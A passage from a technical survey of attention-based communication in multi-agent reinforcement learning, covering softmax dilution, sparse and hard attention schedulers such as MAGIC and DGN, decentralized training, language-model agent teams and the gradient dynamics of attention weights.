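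Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that all softmax attention weights shrink towards zero as the number of items $n$ grows, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $\delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. A trained network's scores stay within limits if its inputs do, and most agents' observations meet this condition. In one experiment, they trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item at first, but its weights became more equal as the sets grew beyond the training size.

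How much dilution matters for a team depends on how far apart the trained scores are. In the language model Gemma 2B, Veličković and colleagues found an average gap of 5.7 between a head's highest and lowest scores. A message that scored 5.7 above all the others would get 0.86 of the weight among 50 messages and 0.23 among 1,000. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for swarms, and for agents that run in much larger teams than they trained in. Dividing all the scores by a temperature below 1 sharpens the weights, but it also gives the wrong message more weight if that message has the highest score.

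The alternative is to let fewer messages into the softmax. If a rule admits 5 of the 50 messages and the useful one is among them, its weight is 0.83 again, but if the rule excludes it, it gets no weight, however high its score would have been. Using fewer links also reduces traffic. When 50 agents all send to each other, they exchange 2,450 messages per round, compared with 150 if each receives messages from only three others.

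### Neighbours chosen by distance

The simplest rule involves no learning. In *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Dun and colleagues (2018) let each agent receive messages only from its neighbours, defined by distance or another task-specific measure. In most of their experiments each agent had exactly three neighbours, because their software couldn't handle a varying number. Their system, DGN, has two attention layers with dot-product scores and eight heads. The network that estimates $Q$ takes the agent's own encoding concatenated with the outputs of both layers, so it receives separate summaries at three ranges.

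Agents move, so their neighbours can change at every step. This makes Q-learning less stable, because the old estimate and its target may then depend on different agents. Jiang and colleagues use the first step's graph for both steps when computing the temporal-difference error, and they found that training converged faster.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours in a game where 20 agents could eat food or attack each other. Performance improved from one neighbour to three, but with four it fell back to about the level of one. They take this as evidence that hearing more agents can hurt. Dilution can't explain so large a drop, so something else must be involved, possibly chance. If one message's attention score is 3 higher than each of the others, including the receiver's own, adding a fourth neighbour only lowers its weight from 0.87 to 0.83.

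Choosing agents by distance fails when a relevant agent is far away. Sun, Shen and How (2020), in *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems*, give the example of a long pass in soccer, where the passer must attend to a distant receiver. Someone also has to design a measure of closeness that suits each task. Robots with short-range radios can communicate only with nearby robots anyway, so they just choose which of the available links to use.

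### All pairs, with soft weights

In DICG, every agent is linked to every other, and the attention weights determine how much each link counts. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, chose this partly because a graph of ones and zeros is hard to train by gradient descent. They compute scores in the same form as MAGAT and collect the resulting weights in a matrix $M$, with one row per receiver. If the rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the agents' vectors after $l$ layers, the next layer computes

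$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(M H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W^{(l)}$ a learned matrix. All layers use the same $M$, whereas DGN computes new weights in each layer. At the end, each agent's original encoding is added to the result.

Because DICG never rules out a link, it can learn when distance matters. In a predator-prey game that penalizes predators for trying to catch prey alone, Li and colleagues found that a higher penalty led predators to give more weight to distant teammates. A fixed radius might have excluded those teammates.

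Softmax attention gives every message some weight, so irrelevant messages can dilute useful ones. In one version of DICG, the agents use the aggregated vectors to choose their actions. Its success rate at the traffic junction was 98.1% with up to 5 cars, 80.5% with up to 10 and 22.8% with up to 20. With up to 20 cars, agents that didn't communicate had a success rate of 69.4%. This is consistent with dilution, but the road network and the combined observations also grow with the number of cars, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

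### Weights that can reach zero

A simple way to set some attention weights to zero is to keep the $k$ highest scores and drop the rest. Sun and colleagues object that this cut is not differentiable. A tiny change in two scores can swap the senders ranked $k$ and $k+1$, which makes their weights jump. A sender below the cut also gets no gradient, even if its message would have been useful.

Sparsemax is a smoother alternative, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016. It finds the set of non-negative weights summing to 1 that lies closest to the scores. In practice, this means subtracting one threshold $t$ from all the scores and replacing negative results with zero:

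$$\alpha_{ij} = \max(e_{ij} - t,\ 0), \qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. As a score falls, its weight declines continuously to zero.

Sparsemax also resists dilution. A message that scores at least 1 higher than every other gets all the weight, no matter how many others there are. A message that leads 49 tied messages by only 0.5 still gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.03 under softmax. But sparsemax splits the weight among messages with equally high scores, so each gets little when there are many. As with softmax, a receiver also can't ignore every message.

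Sparsemax always gives the same weights for the same gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues make it adjustable by passing the scores through a small learned network and multiplying the result by a learned number $\gamma$ before applying sparsemax. A larger $\gamma$ widens the gaps and drops more links. The network's design guarantees that a higher score never gets a lower weight. In plain sparsemax, a dropped sender's score doesn't affect the weights, so it gets no gradient. Here, each of the network's outputs depends on a sum over all the scores, so a dropped sender's score can still affect the other weights, and training can in principle bring the sender back.

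In one task, 20 agents had to split into two teams and form two pentagons around the same point. The learned graph had few links between the teams. Within each team it looked like a star, with one agent exchanging messages with all the others. A star connects a group with the fewest possible links, and the system's two rounds of messages were enough for information to travel between any two agents in a star.

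These zeros save computation but, as with TarMAC's weights, no bandwidth, unless agents send short keys first and the full content only on request.

A system can also learn a threshold $t$ directly and keep the link from $j$ to $i$ only if $e_{ij}$ is above $t$. Unlike with sparsemax, a receiver with only low scores can then drop every message. However, the choice jumps from 0 to 1 at $t$ and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero and the reward can't train $t$ by gradient descent. A common remedy is to compute gradients as if the jump were a steep, smooth curve. Hard attention has the same problem, and its usual remedy is a version of this one.

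### GA-Comm: drop links, then weight the rest

*Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes GA-Comm, a system that uses separate networks for hard and soft attention. Hard attention keeps or drops each link between agents, and soft attention weights the messages sent over the remaining links.

A recurrent network chooses the links for one receiver by going through the other agents one by one. For each one, it takes the receiver's vector and that agent's vector and outputs 1 for a link or 0 for no link. It runs through the list in both directions, so each choice can depend on the whole team. For example, a car might not need to hear from one car if it already hears from the car in front of it.

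GA-Comm processes agents as a list, so its result can depend on the order of the list even though agents have no natural order. It is also slow to train. Niu, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming*, report that it took twice as long as their own system, MAGIC, with 3 agents and four times as long with 10.

GA-Comm's published formula also doesn't cure dilution. It multiplies each score by the 1 or 0 from hard attention before taking the exponential:

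$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp(g_{ij}\, e_{ij}), \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is 1 for a kept link and 0 for a dropped one. A dropped message therefore still adds 1 to the softmax total, as in MAGIC's released code. If one useful message scores 3 and hard attention drops 49 others, the useful message gets a weight of 0.29, the same as if the others had stayed with scores of 0. Dropping the others removes their content, so the aggregate contains only the useful message, but at 29% of its size, and it would be smaller in a bigger team.

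### MAGIC's scheduler

MAGIC keeps the combination of hard and soft attention but replaces the recurrent network. It calls the part that chooses the links a scheduler. One time step goes as follows:

1. Each agent encodes its observation and its memory of earlier steps as a message.
2. A graph attention layer runs over these messages and gives each agent $i$ a new vector $z_i$, which also reflects the other agents' messages.
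3. For each pair of receiver $i$ and sender $j$, a small network takes $z_i$ and $z_j$ and outputs one number for keeping the link and another for dropping it.
4. A random draw based on these two numbers sets $g_{ij}$ to 1 or 0. The draw for $g_{ji}$ is separate, so one agent can hear another that doesn't hear it.
5. A second graph attention layer weights the messages on the links that remain and aggregates them.

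Like GA-Comm's recurrent network, step 2 lets the choice of one link depend on the rest of the team. But step 2 doesn't depend on the order of the agents, and the small network can process all the pairs at once. The scheduler draws a new graph for each additional round.

In step 5, the published formula puts $g_{ij}$ outside the exponential:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k g_{ik}\exp(e_{ik})}$$

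Dropped messages are therefore left out of the denominator too, so the remaining weights sum to 1. The released code does this only when `normalize` is on. If the scheduler drops all of a receiver's links, including the one to itself, the formula is undefined, and the default code returns an aggregate of zero.

### How a keep-or-drop choice can learn

If a program simply removed the dropped senders from the receiver's list, the loss would give no indication of whether removing them had been a good idea. Because $g_{ij}$ is a factor in the formula, the aggregate has a derivative with respect to it:

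$$\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial g_{ij}} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k g_{ik}\exp(e_{ik})}\,(v_j - c_i)$$

This derivative usually isn't zero even when $g_{ij}=0$. Suppose a receiver keeps two messages with scores of 2 and 1 and values of 10 and 4. Its aggregate is 8.39. A third sender, which the scheduler dropped, has a score of 0 and a value of −2, so the derivative for its link is −1.03. Restoring the link would lower the aggregate by 0.94, so the derivative is a good estimate of the change. If a lower aggregate would reduce the loss, training makes this link more likely.

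MAGIC and GA-Comm both use the Gumbel-softmax method to pass the gradient from $g_{ij}$ through the random draw to the scheduler's parameters. Let $\ell$ be the number for keeping the link minus the number for dropping it. The method adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to $\ell$ and keeps the link if the result is positive. The noise is distributed so that this happens with probability $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so a link with $\ell = 1$ is kept 73% of the time.

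The noise doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so it can be treated as a constant when computing the gradient. That leaves the jump from 0 to 1. In the usual arrangement, the agents use the true 0 or 1 when they act, while backpropagation uses the slope of a smooth curve:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

If $\ell = 1$, $\varepsilon = -0.4$ and the temperature $\tau$ is 1, the link is kept and its gradient is multiplied by 0.23. This factor is the slope of a smooth curve that approximates the real step function. A lower temperature makes the curve closer to a step, but then most gradients are nearly zero and a few are very large.

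### Does the scheduler help?

The most direct test of MAGIC's scheduler is a simulated football task in which three attackers play against a defender and a goalkeeper. Removing the scheduler lowered the success rate from 98.2% to 91.0%. With only three agents, dilution can't be the main reason for the drop. Each attacker could also see everything relevant to it, so extra messages may have distracted more than they helped. Niu and colleagues switched the scheduler off in all their traffic junction experiments, so those results don't measure its effect.

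In a predator-prey episode with ten predators, the learned graph was dense until one of them found the prey and sparse afterwards, when the agents had little left to communicate. The reduction in communication can be small, however. With three predators on a small grid, MAGIC's graph had a density of 0.644, compared with 0.667 for CommNet, in which every agent hears all the others. A density of 1 would mean that every possible link is in use, including each agent's link to itself.

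These densities also leave out the traffic needed to choose the graph. In step 2, the scheduler needs a message from every agent before it can choose which agents should send one. MAGIC can reduce distraction, but it reduces total traffic only if sending information to the scheduler uses less bandwidth than the messages the scheduler eliminates.

### Reaching beyond direct neighbours

A graph with few links can still spread information across a team over several rounds, because each round carries it one link further. If each agent has three neighbours, as in DGN, it can draw on at most 3 others after one round and 12 after two. The number is often lower when neighbours are chosen by distance, because nearby agents tend to have neighbours in common.

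Each communication round takes time and adds another full set of messages. Information also weakens as it passes from agent to agent, because the weights on successive links multiply, as in MAGAT.

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that an agent can also run several layers after a single exchange of messages, by computing them itself on its own copy of the local graph. MAGEC, a system for patrolling robots, runs ten layers this way. This reduces traffic, but agent $i$'s updated vector for agent $j$ may differ from the one $j$ computes for itself, because $i$ doesn't have the messages $j$ received from agents outside $i$'s range.

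Agents with recurrent encoders can also relay information over time, because what they hear at one time step can affect the messages they send at the next. One round of messages per step is then enough to spread information, but slowly. The delay may be acceptable for the location of stationary prey but too long for a warning that a car is about to brake.

### Different classes of agent

The methods above usually apply the same matrices to every message, which assumes that messages mean the same thing whoever sent them. In *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Networks for Learning Diverse Communication*, Seraj, Wang and colleagues (2021) study teams where this assumption is doubtful. Their teams have two classes of agents with different inputs and possible actions. One class can sense the surroundings but not act on the target. The other can act on the target but has no sensors, so it has to rely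 on messages from the first.

Their system, HetNet, gives each class its own encoder and uses separate learned weights depending on the classes involved. In simplified form, the aggregate becomes

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{\kappa(j)\to\kappa(i)}\, x_j$$

where $\kappa(j)$ is the class of agent $j$. With two classes there are four such matrices, one for each combination of sender and receiver class. Each can translate a message into a form that suits the receiver. With five classes there would be 25, and each would have less experience to learn from.

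Sun and colleagues use one attention head for teammates and another for opponents in a soccer game. Each head has its own set of attention weights, so attention to one group doesn't reduce attention to the other. InforMARL instead uses one softmax for both teammates and walls.

### Which methods need a central node

Many of these systems need a central node, a computer that receives every agent's vector, runs the aggregation for the whole team and sends each agent its result. This may be realistic in a warehouse with good wireless coverage, but is much less so for a fleet of drones. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues compare twelve methods, six with a central node and six without. Grouping the methods by whether they still need a central node after training is more practical and gives a slightly different split.

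GAAC is a variant of GA-Comm that uses the graph only in the critic. GACG groups agents with similar recent observations and uses these groups when it draws links, while LTS-CG draws links based on the agents' past trajectories. In LSC, agents elect local leaders. MAGE-X is a navigation system. GPPO and HetGPPO add a graph layer to PPO, with and without parameter sharing respectively.

| Method | How it chooses links | Layers | When the agents act |
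|---|---|---|---|
| DICG | All pairs, soft weights | 2 | No messages, or central node |
| GAAC | Hard, then soft attention | 1 | No messages |
| GA-Comm | Hard, then soft attention | 1 | Central node |
| MAGIC | Hard, then soft attention, new graph each round | 2 or 3 | Central node |
| GACG | Random draw, shaped by groups | 2 | Central node |
| LTS-CG | Random draw, based on past trajectories | 2 | Central node |
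| MAGE-X | Agents in range, then a random draw | 2 | On each agent, but a central node sets goals |
| DGN | Nearby agents | 2 | On each agent |
| LSC | Nearby leaders | 3 | On each agent |
| MAGEC | Nearby agents and places | 10 | On each agent |
| GPPO, HetGPPO | Nearby agents | 1 | On each agent |
| HetNet | Nearby agents, weights by class | 3 | On each agent |

DICG has two entries, one for each version. The survey covers only the version that uses the graph in the critic, where the aggregated vectors help judge actions during training and the agents later act without messages. On the hard traffic junction task, this version succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the version that communicates. So a graph can help a team learn even if the agents don't use it afterwards.

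The table shows a trade-off. Most of the methods that learn which links to keep need a central node when the agents act, because they compare all pairs of agents. Most of those that run on each agent take the graph from the communication range or a fixed rule and learn only the weights. Sun and colleagues' system, which is not among the twelve, partly combines the two approaches. It starts from the physically possible links, and each agent computes for itself which of them get zero weight.

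LSC is another partial exception, since the agents' own observations determine which of them lead. Each agent scores its own suitability, and an agent with no leader in range becomes one if its score is higher than its neighbours'. Ordinary agents report to nearby leaders, the leaders exchange messages with each other, and each leader then reports back to its ordinary agents. In a team of 60 with six leaders, this could take 138 messages if each ordinary agent has one leader and the leaders can all reach each other. It would take 3,540 messages for every agent to send one to every other agent.

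According to the survey, methods that send all messages through a central node have been tested with up to 27 agents, while DGN and LSC ran with 60. Jiang and colleagues tested up to 140 agents in a routing task where each agent was a data packet. A policy trained with 20 packets still beat a shortest-path rule with up to 140. This is encouraging for local graphs, because each packet still had three neighbours, so its softmax didn't grow with the number of packets.

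### Learning without a central node

The methods in the table that run on each agent usually still rely on central training, for example with one network that learns from every agent's experience or a critic that receives the whole team's observations. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026) remove the need for central training in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*. Their method is meant for teams such as off-road or search-and-rescue robots, whose unreliable short-range links may make it impossible to collect everything in one place even during training.

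In DG-MAPPO, each agent estimates the global state from its neighbours' messages over a fixed number of rounds. The layer that does this uses GATv2's attention score, but each agent has its own copy of the parameters. After a training step on its own data, an agent averages these parameters with those of its neighbours. Repeated averaging brings the copies closer together without a central computer. The agents also share an averaged reward, which they can compute by passing numbers between neighbours.

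Both the policy and the value function use the estimated state during and after training, so they have the same information. In ordinary centralized training, the value function evaluates actions using information that the policy never has.

The method assumes that a path of links connects every pair of agents. This alone doesn't guarantee a complete estimate, because the number of rounds is fixed in advance. In a chain of ten robots, information from one end would take nine rounds to reach the other. Averaging parameters and rewards also adds traffic during training.

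Shaik and colleagues report that DG-MAPPO, whose agents exchange messages when they act, matched or beat strong centrally trained methods on StarCraft, simulated football and robot-control tasks. Those methods included MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic, whose agents act without exchanging messages. The comparison therefore shows that a team can learn well without a central critic if its agents can communicate, but DG-MAPPO's advantage may come from the messages rather than the training method. A fairer test would give the centrally trained agents the same messages.

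### Teams of language models

Teams of language models also need a way to choose which agents exchange messages, but their messages are usually text, so a receiver can't add 0.7 of one to 0.3 of another. Instead, it puts whole messages into its prompt, and the model's attention layers then weight the individual words. Each extra message makes the prompt longer and the answer more expensive, but a separate graph network can learn which messages to include.

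*G-Designer* (2024) treats each language model in the team as a node, described by a vector that reflects its role, and adds a node for the task. A graph network uses these vectors to compute a probability for each possible link, then samples a communication graph, so a hard problem can get more links than an easy one. The agents then exchange text along those links. Training treats the graph like an action in reinforcement learning and makes graphs that led to good answers more likely. MAGIC uses the reward to train link probabilities by backpropagating through the messages, but G-Designer can't do this with answer quality because text has no derivative.

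*Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) also chooses how many agents take part. It starts with the largest allowed team, fully connected, and cuts it down for each task. Its "hard pruning" removes whole agents and its "soft pruning" thins out the links between those that remain, so the terms don't correspond to hard and soft attention. Training first covers the links alone, separately for each team size, and then agents and links together. Both systems fit the graph to the task before the agents exchange messages, whereas MAGIC generates a new graph at every time step.

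## Training the weights and the messages together

Communicating agents have to learn both what to send and how much weight to give each message, usually from a single loss. Attending to a sender doesn't help a receiver until that sender's messages are useful, but the training signal that improves those messages reaches the sender through the receivers' attention weights.

### Two gradients

The gradients below are a derivation from the chain rule, so they hold for any differentiable loss. Let $L$ be the loss summed over all agents, and let $g_i = \partial L/\partial c_i$ be its gradient with respect to receiver $i$'s aggregate $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Gradient descent pushes each aggregate in the direction $-g_i$. A small change in sender $j$'s value $v_j$ changes $c_i$ by $\alpha_{ij}$ times as much, so with the scores held fixed

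$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i$$

A sender therefore learns mainly from the receivers that attend to it. In CommNet, every receiver has the same factor of $1/(n-1)$.

Scaling each receiver's gradient by its attention weight can be an advantage. Suppose two receivers need opposite changes to a message, with gradients $g$ and $-g$. If messages are averaged, the gradients cancel and the sender learns nothing from them. If the receivers' weights on the message are 0.9 and 0.1, the sender gets $0.9g - 0.1g = 0.8g$ and adapts to the first receiver. Another sender is then free to adapt to the second.

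For the scores, the softmax derivative is $\partial \alpha_{ik}/\partial e_{ij} = \alpha_{ik}(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - \alpha_{ij})$, where $\mathbb{1}[k=j]$ is 1 if $k=j$ and 0 otherwise. Summing over all the messages that reach $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{ij}} = \sum_k (g_i \cdot v_k)\,\alpha_{ik}\big(\mathbb{1}[k=j]-\alpha_{ij}\big) = \alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - c_i)$$

If moving the aggregate towards $v_j$ would lower the loss, $g_i \cdot (v_j - c_i)$ is negative and gradient descent raises the score of message $j$. Each message is compared with the current aggregate, so a useful message can lose weight to more useful ones. For each receiver, the gradients with respect to the scores sum to zero.

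Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same two formulas for a single attention head trained to classify. They call the comparison with the average an advantage, as in reinforcement learning. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that the score gradient has exactly the form of a policy-gradient update, with the attention weights as the policy.

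With dot-product scores, the gradient continues to the sender's key:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i \cdot (v_j - c_i)\; q_i$$

Gradient descent moves a sender's key towards the queries of receivers that would benefit from more of its message and away from those of receivers that would benefit from less. The attention weight also scales each receiver's contribution to this update, so a receiver that gives a sender almost no weight has almost no effect on that sender's key.

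### Weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01

Suppose a receiver gives these weights to three messages with values 10, 4 and −2, so its aggregate is 9.34. Suppose also that $g = 1$, so a lower aggregate would reduce the loss.

| Sender | Weight | Value | Gradient on value | Gradient on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.09 | −0.481 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −2 | 0.01 | −0.113 |

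The receiver would gain most from sender 3, whose value is furthest in the right direction. But gradient descent raises sender 2's score about four times as fast as sender 3's, because sender 2 already has nine times sender 3's weight. If all three weights were equal, the gradient on sender 3's score would be −2, about 18 times as large as it is here.

The message content has the same problem, because sender 3's value gets a ninetieth of the correction that sender 1's gets. If sender 3 has seen something important but encodes it badly, training hardly improves the encoding, and so does little to raise the weight the receiver gives it.

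A very high weight also slows the score down. Let $\bar v$ be the weighted average of all the messages except $j$'s. Then $v_j - c_i = (1-\alpha_{ij})(v_j - \bar v)$, and the score gradient becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})\; g_i\cdot(v_j - \bar v)$$

The factor in front is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, 0.09 for a weight of 0.9 and 0.01 for a weight of 0.01. The scores of dominant and neglected messages therefore both change slowly, so early preferences can persist.

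Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the weights and the values. If a value helps one receiver slightly more than average, its weight rises. Training then adapts the value more closely to that receiver, which raises the weight again. In a small simulation with five positions, attention concentrated on a few of them within about 100 steps, even though the target labels were random and no input was truly relevant. Sharp weights can therefore come from the loop itself and are not proof that the network has found the right sender.

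They suggest monitoring $\sum_i \alpha_{ij}$, the total weight a value receives. In a team, a total that stays near zero would mean the sender is learning almost nothing from its receivers.

### How parameter sharing softens this

Suppose all agents compute their values with one shared matrix $W$, so that $v_j = W x_j$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i\Big)\, x_j^\top$$

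In the example above, this is $g\,(0.9\,x_1 + 0.09\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_3)^\top$. One descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes sender 3's message by

$$-\eta\, g\,\big(0.9\; x_1\cdot x_3 + 0.09\; x_2\cdot x_3 + 0.01\; x_3\cdot x_3\big)$$

If the internal vectors have length 1 and $x_1\cdot x_3$ and $x_2\cdot x_3$ are both 0.5, the bracket is 0.505, about fifty times the 0.01 that sender 3 would get with its own separate matrix. If $x_3$ is at right angles to the other two vectors, the bracket is still 0.01.

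Parameter sharing therefore transfers corrections between agents in similar situations. Some kinds of observation can still remain poorly trained, such as a rare hazard that no receiver has yet learned to attend to. Agents also change situations over time. Others may ignore a car on an empty road but give it most of their attention at the crossing, and the same parameters learn from both moments. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) makes a similar point about transformers, whose projection matrices accumulate weighted updates over all queries and training examples.

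An agent's messages can also improve when its teammates don't attend to them. The vector an agent sends is often the one its own policy uses, so the agent's own loss also trains that vector. In TarMAC, an agent also attends to its own previous message, so gradients can reach the message that way too.

The optimizer also affects how much small gradients change the weights. Das and colleagues train TarMAC with RMSProp, and Jiang and colleagues train DGN with Adam. Both optimizers divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If every agent had its own network, a neglected sender's consistently small gradients could therefore still produce steps of nearly normal size. With shared parameters, the agents' gradients are added before this division, so the neglected sender's contribution remains small relative to the others. Agarwal and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover such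 optimizers, residual connections or multiple heads.

### Why the weights may stop sharpening

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023) found a reason why attention may stop concentrating despite the feedback loop. They built images from several segments, only one of which determined the label. One network assigned weights to the segments and another classified the result. With soft attention, the second network receives a weighted blend of the segments, as a receiver's policy network receives a weighted blend of messages.

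They then fixed the weight on the relevant segment and trained only the classifier. Even with moderate weights, the classifier's loss eventually approached zero because it learned to classify from the blend. Raising the weight further would then have reduced the loss very little. In the notation above, $g_i$ shrinks, and the score gradient shrinks with it.

One version of hard attention computes the classification loss separately for each segment and averages the losses using the attention weights. The classifier can't compensate for a bad choice of segment, so the incentive to sharpen the attention grows as the weight on the relevant segment rises. This incentive is very small at the start because most of the classifier's input is irrelevant.

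Vashisht and Ramaswamy combined soft and hard attention by training with soft attention first and hard attention afterwards. With five segments, soft attention alone classified 75.3% of images correctly, but only 37.1% were both classified correctly and had at least 0.8 of the attention weight on the relevant segment. The hybrid raised these figures to 76.6% and 59.0%. On a dataset with 100 classes and 20 segments, the second figure was about 67% for both methods.

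All of these tasks were supervised. Reward is a noisier signal, and a receiver's policy can also rely on its own observation, so the effect in a team could be weaker or stronger. The mechanism should still carry over, because the policy network trains alongside the weights and can learn to use blended messages. A team version of the hybrid would train with soft weights first and start dropping links later, whereas MAGIC and GA-Comm train soft and hard attention together.

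The weights can also settle before the content does. Once the messages that a receiver attends to have the same $g_i \cdot v_j$, their scores stop changing, but the values keep changing as long as $g_i$ isn't zero. On a task of predicting the next of eight symbols, Agarwal and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times higher for the values than for the other parameters. Training this way took about 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary training reached in 1,000. They didn't test the higher rate on all the parameters, so the speedup may come just from larger steps.

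### Keeping the weights steady

Agents that must cooperate for several steps may need to attend to the same teammates throughout. DGN encourages this with a penalty on changes in attention from one time step to the next. For $n$ agents and $P$ heads, its loss is

$$L = \frac1n\sum_i\Big[(y_i - Q_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_i^{(p)}(t)\,\big\|\,\alpha_i^{(p)}(t+1)\big)\Big]$$

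The first term is the squared temporal-difference error, with $y_i$ the target for agent $i$'s value estimate $Q_i$. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Jiang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.03 and apply the penalty only to the second attention layer, which they expect to represent more stable relations.

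If an agent's weights move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the divergence is 0.027. If they move to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it is 1.17, more than forty times as much. The penalty therefore discourages sudden switches between teammates but has little effect on small adjustments.

The penalty is a second reason to use the same graph for both steps, besides the faster convergence of Q-learning. The divergence compares the weights neighbour by neighbour, so if a neighbour with a weight of 0.7 moved out of range, its next weight would be 0 and the penalty would be infinite. DGN therefore takes the next step's observations but keeps the current neighbours. It computes both sets of weights with the current network, not the older copy that Q-learning usually uses to compute its targets. The older copy extracts features differently, so some of the divergence would only reflect how far it lagged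 behind.

The penalty helped most clearly in a battle where 20 agents faced 12 stronger enemies, each of which took six hits to kill. The mean reward was 0.91 with the penalty and 0.84 without it, and the kill-to-death ratio was 2.27 compared with 2.06. Jiang and colleagues observed that agents trained without the penalty were more easily distracted when another unit appeared nearby, and so completed fewer encirclements. The gain was slight in the packet-routing task and almost zero in the game where agents share food, neither of which requires agents to work with the same partners for long.

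The penalty acts on the attention weights and has no term for message content. It can affect content only indirectly, because a receiver with steadier attention gives corrections to the same senders for longer. The penalty might hurt performance on tasks that require attention to switch suddenly, such as when a car starts to brake.

### Training messages to predict

An auxiliary loss gives the network something to learn besides reward. In BEPAL, which Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, added to TarMAC-style attention, each agent predicts how all the agents will move and how much reward each will collect. A small decoder makes both predictions from the agent's hidden state $h_i$. With $b_i$ and $p_i$ the predictions and $\bar b$ and $\bar p$ the true values, the loss is

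$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \sum_t\sum_i\Big(\mu\,\mathrm{MSE}(b_i, \bar b) + \nu\,\mathrm{MSE}(p_i, \bar p)\Big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual actor-critic loss and MSE is the mean squared error. The true values come from the simulator, so training has to be centralized. The agents drop the decoder afterwards.

This loss shapes what agents share because the hidden state is also the message. Its gradient at the sender doesn't contain the factor $\alpha_{ij}$, so even a sender with a weight of 0.01 gets a full-sized correction. The loss also adds to $g_i$ at the receiver, because an agent often needs its teammates' messages to predict where those teammates will go.

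The effect was large in simulated football with three attackers and a limited field of view. Teams with both predictions scored in 83.6% of episodes, compared with 8.4% for teams with neither. Removing only the reward prediction lowered the rate to 73.0%, while removing only the motion prediction lowered it to 19.1%. In predator-prey with obstacles, episodes took an average of 22.2 steps with the predictions and 39.4 without them. The limit appears to have been 40 steps, so without the predictions the predators rarely finished in time.

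The predictions added about 8% to the time per training epoch, and learning was slower at first. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to a better hidden state, but that state is both the message and the input to the agent's own policy, so the ablation can't show how much of the improvement came from better messages. Testing the same losses on agents that don't communicate would help separate the effect of better messages from that of better policy input.

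A sender can also predict what a particular teammate will do and write a message for that teammate. *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called MAIC that does this. Sender $j$ uses its own history $h_j$ and the identity of receiver $i$ to draw a random vector $z$ that represents the receiver. It then uses $z$ to write a message with one number for each of the receiver's possible actions. The receiver multiplies these numbers by a weight and adds them to its own estimates of $Q$, so the message can directly raise or lower the estimate for each action.

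Unlike the attention weights discussed so far, the weights that reach one receiver in MAIC can sum to more or less than 1, because each sender divides a total weight of 1 among its receivers. A further loss term penalizes weights that are spread too evenly.

The auxiliary loss for each pair of agents is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid h_j, i)\,\big\|\,q(z \mid h_j, a_i, i)\big)$$

The distribution $q$ is a second learned model that also sees the teammate's action $a_i$. Yuan and colleagues intend the loss to make $z$ informative about that action by raising a lower bound on the mutual information between the two. The published bound is too weak to ensure this. It equals the negative of the divergence, so it can't exceed zero, and mutual information is always at least zero. Both models could ignore the action and still reach a loss of zero.

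On two StarCraft maps, MAIC without teammate modelling did about as well as QMIX, a Q-learning method whose agents don't communicate. That version also couldn't send different messages to different teammates. The result supports tailored messages, but it doesn't show that the auxiliary loss makes them useful.

### Limiting what messages can carry

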